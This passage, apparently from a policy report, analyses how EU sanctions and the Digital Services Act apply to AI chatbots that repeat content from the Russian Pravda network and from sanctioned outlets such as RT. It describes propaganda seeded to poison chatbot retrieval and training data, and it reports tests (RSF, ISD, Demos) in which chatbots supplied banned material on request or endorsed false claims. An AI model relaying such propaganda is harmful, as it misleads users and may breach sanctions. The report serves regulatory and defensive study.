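The sanctions have not visibly slowed the Pravda network. In April 2026, nine months after the listing, DFRLab found it still publishing in large volumes on sites that people in the EU could open. DFRLab counted more than 150 sites and over 80 languages, well above CheckFirst's 88 sites and 47 languages, presumably because the two count differently. CheckFirst's daily article count is also higher than the American Sunlight Project's estimate from before the listing. Those methods differ too, so the counts do not prove growth, but they show no decline.

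The network's five largest sources in March 2026 were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. DFRLab calls this the laundering of sanctioned media, which is true of RT, RIA Novosti and Lenta. TASS's director is under EU sanctions but TASS itself is not, so an operator who copied only from TASS would not be relaying an EU-sanctioned outlet. For Komsomolskaya Pravda, DFRLab cites only sanctions on one of its correspondents.

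DFRLab attributes the continued access partly to the member states, which are responsible for blocking content and do so unevenly. That explains why a banned outlet's website still opens, but it explains less about TigerWeb, because an asset freeze does not require anyone to block the company's sites. A German internet provider that carries a Pravda site is not paying TigerWeb, so it complies fully with the freeze. Blocking depends on the separate broadcasting ban, which does not list TigerWeb.

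The freeze had few assets to block. TigerWeb's known customers are local, its servers were in Russia, and EU restrictions on trade with Crimea since 2014 had already left it few reasons to hold money in Europe. The copying also costs too little for a loss of income to stop it. Ukraine, which has the strongest reason to act, had not sanctioned TigerWeb or Shevchenko by the time of DFRLab's study.

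Sanctions probably work better on people who want something from Europe. Listing an SDA caricaturist or system administrator may deter others from taking such jobs if they hope to travel or work for a foreign company later, though nobody has published evidence of this effect. The agency's history is discouraging because the EU first sanctioned it in 2023, over the war in Ukraine. Its leaked chatbot plan was for 2026, so its staff very likely worked on the plan while the agency's European assets were frozen.

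## The EU broadcasting ban and chatbot answers

The asset freeze on TigerWeb restricts its money and property. The EU restricts what Russian outlets publish through a separate measure, the *broadcasting ban*, which prohibits anyone in the EU from distributing the content of media outlets that the Council has named. The Council adopted it on 1 March 2022, within a week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with television channels, websites and apps in mind. Europeans can now also read these outlets through chatbots that quote, summarise or link to their articles. No court appears to have ruled on whether AI companies break the ban when their chatbots do this.

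### The text and the lists

Article 2f of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main set of restrictions on trade with Russia, prohibits "operators" from broadcasting "any content by" the organisations named in Annex XV. They also may not "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" the broadcasting of such content. The ban applies to any means of transmission, and the text's examples include cable, satellite, internet providers, video-sharing platforms and apps.

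In May 2025 the Council added Article 1c, a near-copy of Article 2f, to Regulation 2024/2642, the regulation under which it sanctioned TigerWeb two months later. Article 1c also suspends the named outlets' broadcasting licences and forbids advertising in their content. As of 16 March 2026 the Council had not listed any outlets in Annex V, the list for Article 1c, so Article 2f was the only ban that an AI company could breach.

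By 31 July 2024, Annex XV listed RT and Sputnik with their subsidiaries, nine Russian television channels, the newspapers *Izvestia* and *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the news agency RIA Novosti and a few websites, according to Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation. The Council added eight more outlets in February 2025, including Lenta, SouthFront and the Strategic Culture Foundation. Neither group includes TASS, which is the Pravda network's largest source, or TigerWeb and its sites.

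### AI companies as operators

The regulation does not define "operator", but the Court of Justice did on 2 July 2026, in a case about three Germans whose blog had carried RT Germany's videos four times in 2023. The blog was free to read, but its readers had donated about €60,000. A court in Saarbrücken had asked whether people who live on donations can be operators, because guidance from the European Commission had limited the term to commercial or professional activity.

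In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an operator is anyone "directly or indirectly responsible for making available or transmitting that content" to the public, regardless of money or the scale and duration of the activity. It also held that the Commission's guidance was not binding and had narrowed the ban without any basis in the text. According to the Court's press release, *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today* (2026), the ruling binds other national courts that face the same issue.

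An AI company easily fits this definition because it decides which websites its software may search and delivers the answer. The company could object that it never chose the RT article, because the software found it in response to a user's question. *Advocate General Norkus opinion on meaning of “operator” in Reg 833* (Lester, 2026) reports that Norkus, the court's adviser, had tied "operator" to control, direction or management of the broadcasting process. But he also wanted a technologically neutral reading, and a company that can exclude a website from its chatbot's searches has the relevant kind of control.

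The case against a company is weaker when it only sells access to a model and another firm builds the chatbot, because that firm decides what the public sees. The model's developer might still "enable" or "facilitate" the broadcast, but a court would have to limit the meaning of those words, which could otherwise cover even the firm that supplies the electricity.

### Whether an answer is a broadcast

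The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (European Commission, 2026) on the ban defines broadcasting as distributing "any type of content in the broadest possible meaning" to an audience, including short extracts and news items online. This is much broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, which does not cover a reply to one person's question.

The regulation names internet providers as an example of a means of distribution, although they send a page only to the subscriber who asks for it. This weakens any argument by an AI company that one user is not an audience. The company could better argue that a provider delivers the same RT page to everyone, whereas a chatbot composes a new text each time.

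The closest precedent is the Commission's treatment of search engines. In an email of 4 March 2022, the European Commission (2022) explained that a search engine brings content to people who would never have found the page themselves, so one that kept showing RT and Sputnik would help the public reach them. It concluded that search companies must remove links to the two outlets, along with their short descriptions, from results for EU users. The email was expressly informal and did not bind the Commission, but the Commission's later guidance also lists search engines among the services the ban covers.

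A chatbot that searches the web does the same thing with a longer description, and it also sends some readers to the source. According to an Insight News Media analysis reported by the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso, chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last quarter of 2025. These visits were a small fraction of the larger outlets' traffic, and some may have come from outside Europe, but the ban has no minimum number of readers.

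The Commission's published guidance does not apply this reasoning to chatbots. None of its eleven answers mentions them, including the answer on operators, which the Commission updated on 17 July 2026. ISD had asked the Commission nine months earlier to explain how the sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a banned outlet.

### Four kinds of answer

The remaining element is "any content by" a named outlet. Its effect depends on what the chatbot produces.

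Quoting RT verbatim in a chatbot answer is very probably a breach of the ban, even if a user asks what RT is reporting today and the chatbot copies only three sentences from its front page. The ban has no minimum length. One of the German defendants argued for an exception for isolated publications of negligible scope, but the court refused because people could then avoid the ban by splitting content into fragments. A model might also recite an RT article from its training data, as a Llama model did when DFRLab tested it. The user would again receive RT's text, but the company could more plausibly plead ignorance.

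A chatbot may paraphrase RT's claims in its own words without citing RT. In the 2022 email, the Commission distinguished between RT content that a social media user reproduces and the user's own content, and admitted that the line might be difficult to draw. A person who reads RT and repeats its argument is expressing an opinion, which deserves protection. A chatbot that condenses one retrieved RT article is more like a search engine showing a result with a description, so the Commission would probably treat the summary as RT's content.

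A claim that the model learned in training is harder to attribute, because it may have appeared in thousands of places, and nobody could show that the sentence the user reads is "by" RT. A company that hides its chatbot's sources is therefore harder to prosecute than one that shows them, even though it misleads readers more.

It is probably lawful for a chatbot to quote RT's account of a massacre if it explains that RT is a banned state outlet and sets out the evidence against the account. In the Commission's view, journalists and other operators may use extracts "in an objective way" to show the kind of information an outlet publishes, as long as this is not a cover for distributing it. GDI holds that citing a sanctioned site need not be a problem if the chatbot names the source, gives context and debunks false claims where appropriate.

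The link is riskier than the quotation because it leads to the whole article without the criticism. The Commission told search engines to remove every link to RT and Sputnik, regardless of the surrounding text. A cautious company would keep the quotation and drop the link, although this would stop readers from checking the quotation.

An RT article remains RT's content wherever it is republished, including on a Pravda site. The German blog was not in Annex XV either, and prosecutors are pursuing its owners for the RT videos on it. A chatbot that quotes an RT article from a Pravda site is therefore in the same legal position as one that quotes RT directly. The ban does not apply to articles the network copied from TASS. Since the network also copies heavily from RIA Novosti, Lenta and RT, the same site can carry both lawful and unlawful articles.

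A chatbot company may not know where an article came from, and Regulation 833/2014 offers the same defence of ignorance as the rules on asset freezes. That defence has become weaker since VIGINUM and DFRLab published their reports on the Pravda network. The Commission also thinks the ban extends to new web domains "used to circumvent the prohibition", which could mean that companies must block the Pravda sites altogether. But the Commission was answering a question about the banned outlets' own new addresses, and a court might hesitate to apply that answer to another company's sites that also carry lawful material.

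### Why the freeze on TigerWeb does not fill the gap

Citing a Pravda site involves no payment to TigerWeb, so it does not normally breach the freeze on the company's assets. However, the Commission interprets the asset freezes in another regulation more broadly, and has applied that interpretation to several Russian media outlets. It considers that distributing a sanctioned person's content, even for free, can amount to giving them economic resources, because the visibility may help them earn money from advertising or sales. If the same interpretation applied to TigerWeb, linking to a Pravda site could breach the freeze.

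This is unlikely to be right for TigerWeb. Extra readers bring the Pravda sites no visible income, and the network did not write the articles. The structure of Regulation 2024/2642 also suggests otherwise, because the Council added Article 1c to gain the power to ban an outlet's content, and it would hardly have needed that power if the freeze already had that effect. The Council could have listed TigerWeb in Annex V when it froze the company's assets, but did not.

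### What chatbots do with banned outlets

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom organisation, asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied full summaries with headlines, links and verbatim excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused.

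RSF's test shows that several companies let their chatbots deliver the banned material on request, and that blocking it is technically possible. It does not show how often ordinary users receive the material, because RSF asked for it by name. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that some chatbots had first come across web pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions. A chatbot reading such a page does not mean that its company knew about it. But OpenAI can no longer claim to be unaware of the problem, since it has told RSF that it takes the findings seriously and will look more closely at them.

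In the ISD study, Maristany de las Casas put 15 questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, for a total of 300 queries. None of the questions asked for a particular outlet. Each of five topics had a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. He used new accounts and virtual private networks that made his connections appear to come from Spain, France, Germany and Italy.

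Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18 percent of the answers. The rate was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited the most such sources and Gemini the fewest. Gemini also declined to answer some of the loaded questions. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

The 18 percent includes "state-attributed" sources that the ban does not cover, so it is not a rate of breaches. Among them are official bodies, such as the Russian foreign ministry, and Yevgeny Prigozhin's fake human-rights group, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under an asset freeze but not the broadcasting ban. But chatbots also cited RT, Sputnik and the Strategic Culture Foundation, which are all listed in Annex XV.

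In one of ISD's examples, ChatGPT was asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. Alongside verified sources, it cited an English-language RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. A filter that blocked only RT's own web addresses would have missed the repost.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) describes a study by Demos, a British think tank. Demos took 50 claims, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products, from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under EU sanctions. It turned the claims into questions in English, German and French and put them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral. In 16.6 percent of the answers, the model endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or presented the foundation's work as a legitimate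 part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model, GPT-4.1 Mini, which was available only to software developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished between its raw models and its finished product, Vibe Work. A source familiar with Anthropic pointed to its enforcement systems and threat intelligence team. xAI and Google did not reply. The objections from OpenAI and Mistral are fair, since the public mostly uses finished products, but RSF later also got banned material from ChatGPT and Vibe.

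*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda* may give readers the impression that all of these answers broke EU law. It correctly calls the foundation an "EU-sanctioned outlet", but the sanction is an asset freeze, like TigerWeb's. Quoting the foundation breaches Article 2f only if the quoted article comes from an outlet in Annex XV. The Demos results show how badly some models judge their sources, but they are weak evidence about whether chatbots breach the broadcasting ban.

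### The broad and the narrow reading

On a broad reading of Article 2f, an AI company breaches the ban whenever its chatbot retrieves a banned outlet's article and passes its substance to a user in the EU. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only the outlet's own material, so a chatbot may summarise an RT article but not reproduce or link to it.

The purpose of the ban supports the broad reading. In the German case, the court repeatedly preferred the interpretation that would keep Russian propaganda from the public, and it rejected exceptions that would make the ban easy to avoid. The ban would achieve little if it stopped people from opening RT's website but let them have a chatbot summarise it, article by article. The search-engine precedent also supports the broad reading, because the Commission did not limit its demand to links.

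Supporters of the narrow reading can point to the penalties. In Germany, a breach carries between three months and five years in prison, or at least a year for someone acting professionally. European courts require criminal offences to be clear enough for people to know in advance what is forbidden, and neither the regulation nor the Commission's guidance on it mentions chatbot summaries.

Their other argument is free expression. The EU's General Court considered this in *RT France v Council*, a challenge to the ban by RT's French subsidiary, and dismissed the case on 27 July 2022. The court accepted that the ban restricted freedom of expression but found it proportionate. RT was under the permanent control of the Russian leadership and had supported the invasion, the ban was temporary, and the company could still carry out research and interviews in the EU. The court also thought that a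 milder measure, such as making the channel display a warning, would have been less effective.

This last point is bad news for AI companies that hope a warning label will be enough. But the judges were weighing a state broadcaster's interest in reaching an audience, not the much stronger interest in an accurate answer of a student who asks a chatbot how RT covered the invasion. A court could permit that answer under the Commission's allowance for objective reporting without adopting the narrow reading as a whole.

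The broad reading is more persuasive for articles that a chatbot retrieves from the web, because the company knows which site each one came from and can block that site. Claims that a model learned in training would rarely breach the ban, even under the broad reading, since nobody can trace them to a banned outlet.

### Who could enforce the ban

The member states enforce EU sanctions through their sanctions authorities, media and telecoms regulators and public prosecutors. The Commission can take a government to court for failing to do so, but it cannot fine a company under the sanctions rules. In May 2024, some governments had still not blocked the banned sites after two years, and the Commission described implementation as "the competence and responsibility of the member states" (De La Feld, 2024, *Sputnik and other Russian propaganda sites still active in the EU*).

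RSF wants the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is failing to limit the risk of disinformation in ChatGPT, and to open infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. The first request concerns the Digital Services Act, which the Commission can enforce directly against companies. Neither The Insider nor Nilsson-Julien reports any action by the Commission or a national authority.

A government that did act would have jurisdiction over all the companies concerned. Like the asset freeze, the ban binds EU companies everywhere and foreign companies only for their business in the EU. The Commission has applied this rule to satellite operators, which may not sell capacity for a banned channel even if it broadcasts only outside the EU. By the same logic, the French company Mistral would have to keep RT out of its answers to users in Brazil, while OpenAI would have to do so only for users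 in the EU.

Prosecution would be slow. The Saarbrücken court referred its question in December 2024 and waited 18 months for an answer on the meaning of a single word. A regulator could act faster by telling AI companies which domains to exclude from their chatbots' searches, as regulators already do with internet providers. Lithuania, Austria and Estonia publish lists of domains to block, and an AI company could adopt them without an order. The lists would not include an Azerbaijani news site that carries an RT article. To detect the article, the company would have to compare the text of retrieved pages with what the banned outlets publish.

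## Duties of chatbots under the Digital Services Act

The broadcasting ban covers only material by outlets the Council has named, so a chatbot that repeats a TASS story from a Pravda site does not breach it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, does not list outlets. It requires the largest services to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, public debate and public security, even where the content is lawful. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission extended these duties to ChatGPT, the first chatbot subject to them.

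### Services, operators and illegal content

The Act regulates *intermediary services*, which carry, store or help people find information that someone else has supplied. TigerWeb is not an intermediary when it runs the Pravda sites, because it chooses what to publish on them. In the Act's terms, it is a customer of the firm that hosts them. The Act creates no offence of foreign interference and no penalty for those who run influence operations, leaving them to sanctions and criminal law. Regulators benefit in practice because they can act against an AI company with European customers and revenue without first establishing who is behind a network of websites.

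Anyone can report illegal content to a hosting firm, which may become liable if it then leaves the content online. Content is illegal under the Act if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, and most propaganda breaks neither. Falsely claiming that Zelenskyy banned Truth Social, for instance, is generally not an offence.

In *Regulatory Challenges & Gaps in Addressing Systemic Platform Abuse*, Sessa, Miguel Serrano and McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit, examined twelve incidents around elections in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic and Moldova. They found that the pro-Russian narratives were "borderline" but not necessarily against the law or the platforms' rules. The illegality they did find usually came from who was speaking or how. One operation impersonated news media and government agencies, and Belarusian state radio posted a video against a Polish candidate in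 breach of Poland's election-silence law. The report also counts posts by the Social Design Agency as illegal because the agency is under an asset freeze, but this is debatable because a freeze restricts money, not speech. When researchers reported 279 posts from the agency's Doppelgänger campaign to X, the company replied that the posts broke no rules.

Takedown works even less well for chatbots than for social networks. OpenAI has a form for reporting illegal content, but a chatbot writes each answer for one person and may word the next one differently, so there is often no stored page to remove. The Act's duties to assess and reduce risk fit better because they concern how the service works rather than single items of content. They apply only to search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large.

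### The test for a search engine

Article 3(j) of the Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results in any format. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) tested ChatGPT against this definition six months before the Commission made its decision.

With web search switched on, ChatGPT easily meets most of the definition of a search engine. Users can ask about anything, and results can take any format, including a paragraph that combines several pages. ChatGPT doesn't cover every website, partly because publishers can opt out, but they can also opt out of Google, which indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. The preamble to the EU's AI Act supports this reading, as it describes how a chatbot that searches websites and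 combines what it finds into one answer may be providing a search engine.

The term "intermediary service" is awkward to apply. The Act describes three types of intermediary service, which transmit, temporarily copy or host information that users supply, but it does not assign search engines to any of them. Lorente and Gardhouse class search engines as hosts because they store people's queries. This is a little strained, since people do not use search engines to store queries. But the Act defines search engines as intermediary services, so the gap is a drafting fault that affects Google as much as OpenAI.

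The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a very large online search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer count of 185.6 million for the six months to September, more than 50% higher than a year earlier.

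OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027. Some press reports, including Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026), give it as the end of November, only three months after the decision.

The label may also affect liability. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI a legal shield. Platforms are hosts, and the Act protects hosts from liability for illegal content that they do not know about. But this protection covers information that users supply. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, so OpenAI would probably have gained less from the platform label than Stan suggests.

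### Answers without a web search

ChatGPT often answers from what it learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches the web for 46 percent of prompts, which would leave about half of its answers without a retrieved page. It is unclear whether the new duties extend to these answers. This matters for seeding because, if they do not, OpenAI has to examine pages that reach users through search but not claims the model learned from its training data.

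The narrow view, as Stan describes it, is that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval function but not its conversational one. The user figures support this view because they count only people who use search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it to the decision on Snapchat, which the Commission designated because of its social network, not its messaging.

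They also give an argument for the wider view. Article 34 requires a provider to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service and its "related systems", and they say the chat function could be such a system. Even if it is not, they think the assessment has to cover the model more broadly, from its training data to the ranking of its sources, because all of this shapes the information users receive.

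The argument that ChatGPT's chat function is a related system of its search engine is strong where a search happens or should have happened. The same model decides whether to search, reads the retrieved pages and writes the answer. If a user asks about last week's fighting in Ukraine and ChatGPT answers from memory, the search function has failed by not starting, and OpenAI can hardly leave that out of an assessment of its search engine. The argument is weaker for a long conversation in which nobody would expect a search. OpenAI could reply that a related system is one that supports the search engine, whereas the chat function is a separate product that search supports.

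Lorente and Gardhouse go further and treat even a model without web access as a search engine, since it stores knowledge from much of the internet and produces it on request. This reading is too broad, because the definition requires a search of websites and such a model does not search any. The passage in the AI Act's preamble that they rely on also describes a chatbot that performs searches.

### Google's AI answers and other chatbots

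The Commission designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in 2023. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, are part of Google Search, so Google already has to assess the risks they create even though they have no designation of their own. In March 2024 the Commission asked both search engines and six large platforms how they were dealing with the risks of generative AI, including false answers and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Two months later it ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about the AI features in Bing.

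It is less certain whether the Act's duties cover stand-alone chatbots from the same companies. Google's Gemini app and Microsoft's Copilot draw on the companies' search engines but are separate products. A gap in coverage would matter because Copilot produced most of the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found.

When a company builds a chatbot into a designated platform, the platform's duties also cover the chatbot. According to MLex's *Meta to submit AI chatbot risk assessment 'shortly,' EU's Virkunnen says* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in June 2025 that Meta would soon submit a risk assessment for its chatbot, Meta AI. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings over X's use of Grok after the chatbot produced sexualised images of real people.

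The Commission had not designated Claude, Mistral's chatbot or similar chatbots when it designated ChatGPT. Virkkunen said then that the Commission "will not hesitate" to designate any platform that meets the threshold, and Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises providers of chatbots with web search to start preparing. A search engine with fewer than 45 million users mainly has to publish its terms, user numbers and transparency reports. Mistral's chatbot could therefore repeat the same Pravda page as ChatGPT, and Mistral would have had no duty under the Act to look for the problem beforehand. A threshold based on users is defensible because a mistake on a larger service misleads more people, but the chatbots with the weakest safeguards may be among those below it.

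### What Articles 34 and 35 require

Under Article 34, a designated service must assess its *systemic risks* every year and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The Act lists four groups of risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including free expression and media pluralism; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors, well-being or victims of gender-based violence. Foreseeable effects count as well as actual ones, so the Commission can act before seeding has damaged an election.

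Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks that the service finds. Its examples include changes to design, algorithms, content moderation and terms of use. The service chooses among them and must consider their effect on fundamental rights.

Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 specifies when a risk becomes systemic. The most detailed attempt to do so for Russian campaigns is the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023), a study that applies both articles to Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. The Commission commissioned the study, but it presents only its authors' views. It draws on monitoring that the campaign group Reset organised after the invasion, and tracks pro-Kremlin accounts on the major platforms in more than ten European languages during 2022, before the duties applied.

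Under their method, analysts first judge how dangerous the content is in its context, using criteria borrowed from a United Nations test for incitement to hatred. These are the circumstances, the speaker, the form of the message, the audience and the likelihood of harm. Analysts then measure how many people see the content. The more dangerous it is, the smaller the audience needed to make the risk systemic. Russian state media clearly posed a systemic risk by this measure. They openly called for violence during a war and, together with other Kremlin-backed accounts, had at least 165 million subscribers and 16 billion views.

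The study's most useful finding for chatbots is that overall risk did not fall much after platforms restricted the accounts of state media. Engagement with those accounts fell, but nearby accounts with similar content picked up the audience. Each platform had also looked only at its own product, while the operators moved people between several. An AI company that blocks one list of Pravda domains could easily repeat this mistake.

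Subscriber and view counts, which measure how far a post spreads, apply less well to chatbots because chatbots have no posts or followers. The equivalent is the number of answers that repeat a false claim, and only the company that runs the chatbot can count those.

### Whether seeding manipulates the service

Article 34 also requires providers to analyse how far "intentional manipulation of their service" adds to their risks, "including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation". The examples in the Act's preamble are fake accounts, bots and other deceptive uses of a service. The operator of the Pravda network, however, may never have used ChatGPT. It publishes pages on its own sites, and OpenAI's software, or that of its search suppliers, collects them.

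Seeding that aims at retrieval fits the clause well, though an AI company could argue that it manipulates the web and not the service. This argument is weak for a search engine, because people mostly manipulate search engines from outside, with copied pages, invented sites and bought links. If manipulation from outside did not count, the clause would mean very little for search engines, although Article 34 expressly applies to them. The word "including" also shows that fake accounts and bots are only examples of manipulation.

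Training data fits less well, because a page may enter a dataset years before the company releases the model, when the service does not yet exist. The operator has arguably still manipulated a component of the later service, but whether that is enough depends on the same "related systems" argument that applies to answers without a web search.

The other element, intent, remains disputed for the Pravda network. A provider does not have to prove it, because the duty is to analyse whether manipulation influences the risk, and a serious public allegation is reason enough to look. Article 34 would still cover the risk if the network's pages filled data voids by accident and a chatbot repeated them to voters, because the risk would stem from the functioning of the service. Evidence of intent would mainly affect the remedy. Someone who seeds content on purpose will respond to a block by moving to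 new domains, while an operator who copies content automatically and has no interest in chatbots may not notice the block.

### A risk assessment for seeding, worked through

France elects a president in April 2027, about three months after ChatGPT's new duties begin. Article 34 requires risk assessments to take account of particular member states and languages, so OpenAI's first assessment should consider that election. The assessment could cover seeding roughly as follows.

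To gather evidence, OpenAI could start with its own records. It could take the lists of Pravda sites that VIGINUM and CheckFirst publish and count how often ChatGPT's searches returned those sites to users in France, how often the model read a page and how often it cited one. Other websites carry the same stories, so it would also compare the text of retrieved pages with the network's articles. Testers would then ask ChatGPT a fixed set of neutral questions in French many times, with search on and off, and record how often it stated a false claim as fact. The answers without search would give a rough idea of what the model had absorbed in training.

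The probability can then be estimated. Suppose that each of the 185.6 million monthly search users in the EU asks 20 questions a month that trigger a search, and that one question in 100,000 falls into a data void that pro-Russian pages have filled. ChatGPT would face about 37,000 such questions a month. If it presented the claim as true at the rates GDI found for Claude (20 percent) and Mistral (34 percent), it would mislead users between 7,400 and 12,600 times a month, out of 3.7 billion answers. The 20 questions and the one in 100,000 are invented, and GDI's rates are for other companies' models, but OpenAI can replace all of these figures with real ones.

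Under the 2023 study's rule, more dangerous content can pose a systemic risk with a smaller audience. Whether 10,000 misleading answers a month pose such a risk therefore depends on what they are about.

| Claim in the answer | Severity | Probability | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong polling day | Very high, because people lose their vote | Low, since official pages are plentiful | Answer only from the election authorities |
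| An invented bribery story about a candidate, two days before the vote | High, with little time to correct it | Moderate, because fact-checkers have not caught up | State that no independent source confirms it |
| A made-up telephone call between Zelenskyy and a foreign leader | Low for each answer | Higher, as nobody else writes about it | Name the source and its Russian origin |

The preamble also lists a harm's reach and reversibility as factors to consider. OpenAI keeps most users' conversations, so it could in principle send a correction to users who received a false answer, which a newspaper cannot do for its readers. A correction would help with the bribery story if OpenAI sent it within a day, but it would not help someone who had already missed the vote.

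OpenAI should probably block the known domains, which is the easiest measure, but it should not expect much from this, because a block list did not reduce the number of answers that agreed with the claims in GDI's small experiment. It would be better for the model to check whether the pages it has found are copies of one another, and to avoid stating a recent claim as fact if they all go back to a single source. This would disadvantage honest local newspapers, which are often the only source for a story. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that AI-generated answers draw on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and that providers warn users about possible errors.

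OpenAI would then repeat the same test to see whether the false answers had become rarer. A recent case suggests that the Commission will look for this. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) announced its preliminary view that Meta had not done enough about fraudulent advertisements. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged through four yearly assessments, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also faulted Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that posted advertisements in bulk, often automatically. An AI company that mentions seeding in every report and changes nothing would invite the same objection. The Commission would have a harder case, however, because fraud is illegal and most propaganda is not.

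### Audits and outside researchers

An independent auditor must check each year whether a designated service has met its duties, and the service must respond to the auditor's recommendations. In the example, the auditor could rerun a sample of the French questions, check the counts against the raw logs and ask why OpenAI rejected a measure. The company pays the auditor, which is a weakness.

A provider sends its risk assessment to the Commission soon after finishing it, but has up to three months after receiving the audit to publish the report. The services that came under these duties in August 2023 published their first reports in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first report would appear around April 2028, a year after the French election.

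Article 40 lets *vetted researchers* request internal data to study systemic risks or to judge whether a company's measures work. This data could answer some of the questions that outside tests have left open. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and apply to a national regulator. For OpenAI, this is the Irish regulator, because its EU service runs from Ireland. A university team could request data on how often users' questions led ChatGPT to Pravda sites, by language and month. NewsGuard probably could not, because it is a company. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, is already using Article 40 to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

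Article 40(12) separately gives researchers a right to access data that is publicly accessible on a service, without vetting. On a social network, this includes millions of posts. A chatbot shows almost nothing in public, so the right is less useful there unless it also allows researchers to query the chatbot automatically and collect the answers. It is unclear whether it does.

Companies can object to a request on grounds of security or trade secrets. Some have resisted more openly, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data. Sessa and colleagues also see an obstacle on the researchers' side. Much of their own evidence described incidents without the detailed data a regulator needs, and they could not always tell whether anyone had reported the content to the platform or how the platform had responded. Researchers who test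 a chatbot should therefore record the exact question, the date, the country, the full answer and any reply from the company.

### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

The Act lets companies choose their measures, and the Code of Conduct on Disinformation suggests some. The code began in 2018 as a voluntary Code of Practice, which its signatories strengthened in June 2022. In February 2025 the Commission recognised it as a code of conduct under the Act, effective that July. Auditors now check whether designated services keep the commitments they have signed.

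Under the Code's commitments most relevant to seeding, signatories are to agree on a list of manipulative techniques, act against them and exchange information about operations that cross several services. If Microsoft found a new group of Pravda domains in Bing, it could warn other search companies the same day. Most of the Code was written for posts, advertisements and accounts, and none of its commitments cover propaganda in chatbots' training data.

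Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were signatories when the Code came under the Act, along with fact-checkers, advertising groups and research organisations such as NewsGuard. Twitter, now X, left in 2023, and Telegram never joined. OpenAI was not a signatory either. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can choose their commitments. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results.

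The 2023 study gives reason not to rely on the Code. Most large platforms had signed it by mid-2022 but carried out their commitments only intermittently, and engagement with pro-Kremlin accounts rose by 22 percent from January to May 2023. Most of the increase came from Twitter, while engagement on Facebook fell by 20 percent. The study recommended turning the Code into a code of conduct backed by a regulator, which the Commission has since done. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission may take into account a service's refusal to join a code without good reason. OpenAI therefore has some incentive to sign or to explain why it won't.

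### Crisis measures and fines

Article 36 contains a faster procedure for a crisis, which the Act defines as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. If the board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require designated services to examine whether they contribute to the threat, take measures and report back. The company chooses the measures. The requirement lasts at most three months and can be extended once by three more. Legislators added this article after Russia invaded Ukraine.

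A seeding campaign alone would not meet this definition on current evidence. It might if it accompanied an attack on a member state, for example if chatbots were giving people false evacuation instructions. Even then, the article would work better for retrieval than for training, because a company can stop a chatbot from retrieving a website within hours but needs much longer to correct a model.

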